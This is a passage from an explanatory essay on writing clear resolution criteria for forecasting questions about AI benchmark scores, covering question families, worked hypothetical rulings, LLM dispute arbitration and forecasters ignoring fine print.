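Most of the uncertainty in this example is about whether the operator will confirm a high score, and the spending limit hardly matters. The price of a single market with unclear rules can't show this, because it combines all the readings of those rules. Comparing the versions can also expose inconsistent forecasts. Each of the last three resolves yes whenever the draft does, so the draft can't have a higher probability than any of them.

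*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) similarly grades predictions using low-end and high-end versions of a claim. AI systems met the low-end version for mathematics by solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. They hadn't met the high-end version for game design, which required at least ten hours of play that the author considered as good as a particular text adventure. Publishing both versions makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, though the game design criterion still depends on one person's taste.

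A family of questions takes more work to forecast and divides traders' attention. Changing three conditions one at a time requires four questions, but testing every combination requires eight. The outcomes are also closely related. If the operator measures 95% under the strictest rules, all four versions in the table resolve Yes, and an optimistic forecaster gets credit four times for one event. For this kind of reason, Bosse and colleagues recommend that questions in a test of forecasting skill be as independent as possible.

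The third method is to publish rulings on hypothetical cases when the question opens. For the draft, the author could include these:

- A developer reports 92%, but the operator measures 88%. This is a No unless another system qualifies.
- A developer announces a system on 20 December 2027, and the operator publishes a score of 91% on 15 February 2028. This is a Yes if the system met the other conditions.
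- A system writes 50 drafts, chooses one without the answer key and submits it. The drafts count as one answer.

Examples are often easier to understand than definitions, and they show how several clauses work together. They can also contradict the general rule, so the author has to say which takes precedence. The AI Digest's 2026 survey has a general ban on unfair advantages and gives pass@k as an example of what it excludes.

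*Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion of how to resolve forecasts, contrasts writing the details in advance with stating principles and deciding the details as they come up. The second approach copes better with surprises, but each ruling can change what earlier forecasts mean. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) therefore treats a market's rules as a series of versions. If an author rules in June that developers' scores don't count, a fall from 75% in May to 30% in July would look like bad news about AI to someone who didn't know about the ruling.

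An author can also test a draft by checking whether several people agree on how it applies to the hypothetical cases. Using AI models instead costs less but is less reliable. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested whether five models with web search could reproduce the final decisions in 259 disputed Polymarket markets. According to Mahrous, earlier research found that language models can reproduce such rulings but can't identify in advance which markets will end in a dispute. Even if several models agree on a draft, people may still read it differently.

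One strict question with three or four worked examples seems best for most benchmark forecasts. A family of related questions is worth the extra work when plausible readings give very different forecasts and people care about more than one of those readings.

### What if nobody reads the fine print?

A drawback of a 160-word set of criteria is that many forecasters probably won't read it. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a trader who had bet on a doubling time below three months admitted not having read exactly how the resolver would determine it. Another trader expected a time horizon of 19 to 24 hours by the end of the year and asked which answer that implied. That forecast was compatible with almost any of the answers, because the rule fits a line through a year of record-setting models instead of using only the last one.

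In the 2025 survey, some people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum that Epoch calculated from the survey's background information. Epoch suspects that they hadn't considered the maximum. Similar mistakes cost people money in a Kalshi market that *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites. The market's rules required student-debt relief to come through a law or an executive order, but the relief came by another route.

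Fine print that forecasters don't read still helps the resolver settle cases that would otherwise lead to an argument, but it doesn't improve the forecast. If most people assume that scores reported by developers count, they might answer 80% to a question whose rules justify 30%. In a prediction market, traders who read the rules can profit by correcting the price, but nothing similar corrects a survey's median.

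Shortening the criteria only partly solves the problem, because leaving out a condition brings the ambiguity back. Mahrous found that, within the same topic and period, Polymarket contracts attracted more trading when they were more specific and less when their descriptions were longer. Question writers should therefore try to be specific in fewer, simpler words.

They should also put the most important condition in the title. The draft's title could be "Will benchmark B's operator measure a score of 90% for an AI announced by the end of 2027?" This is only five words longer than the original, and even a careless reader can see whose score counts.
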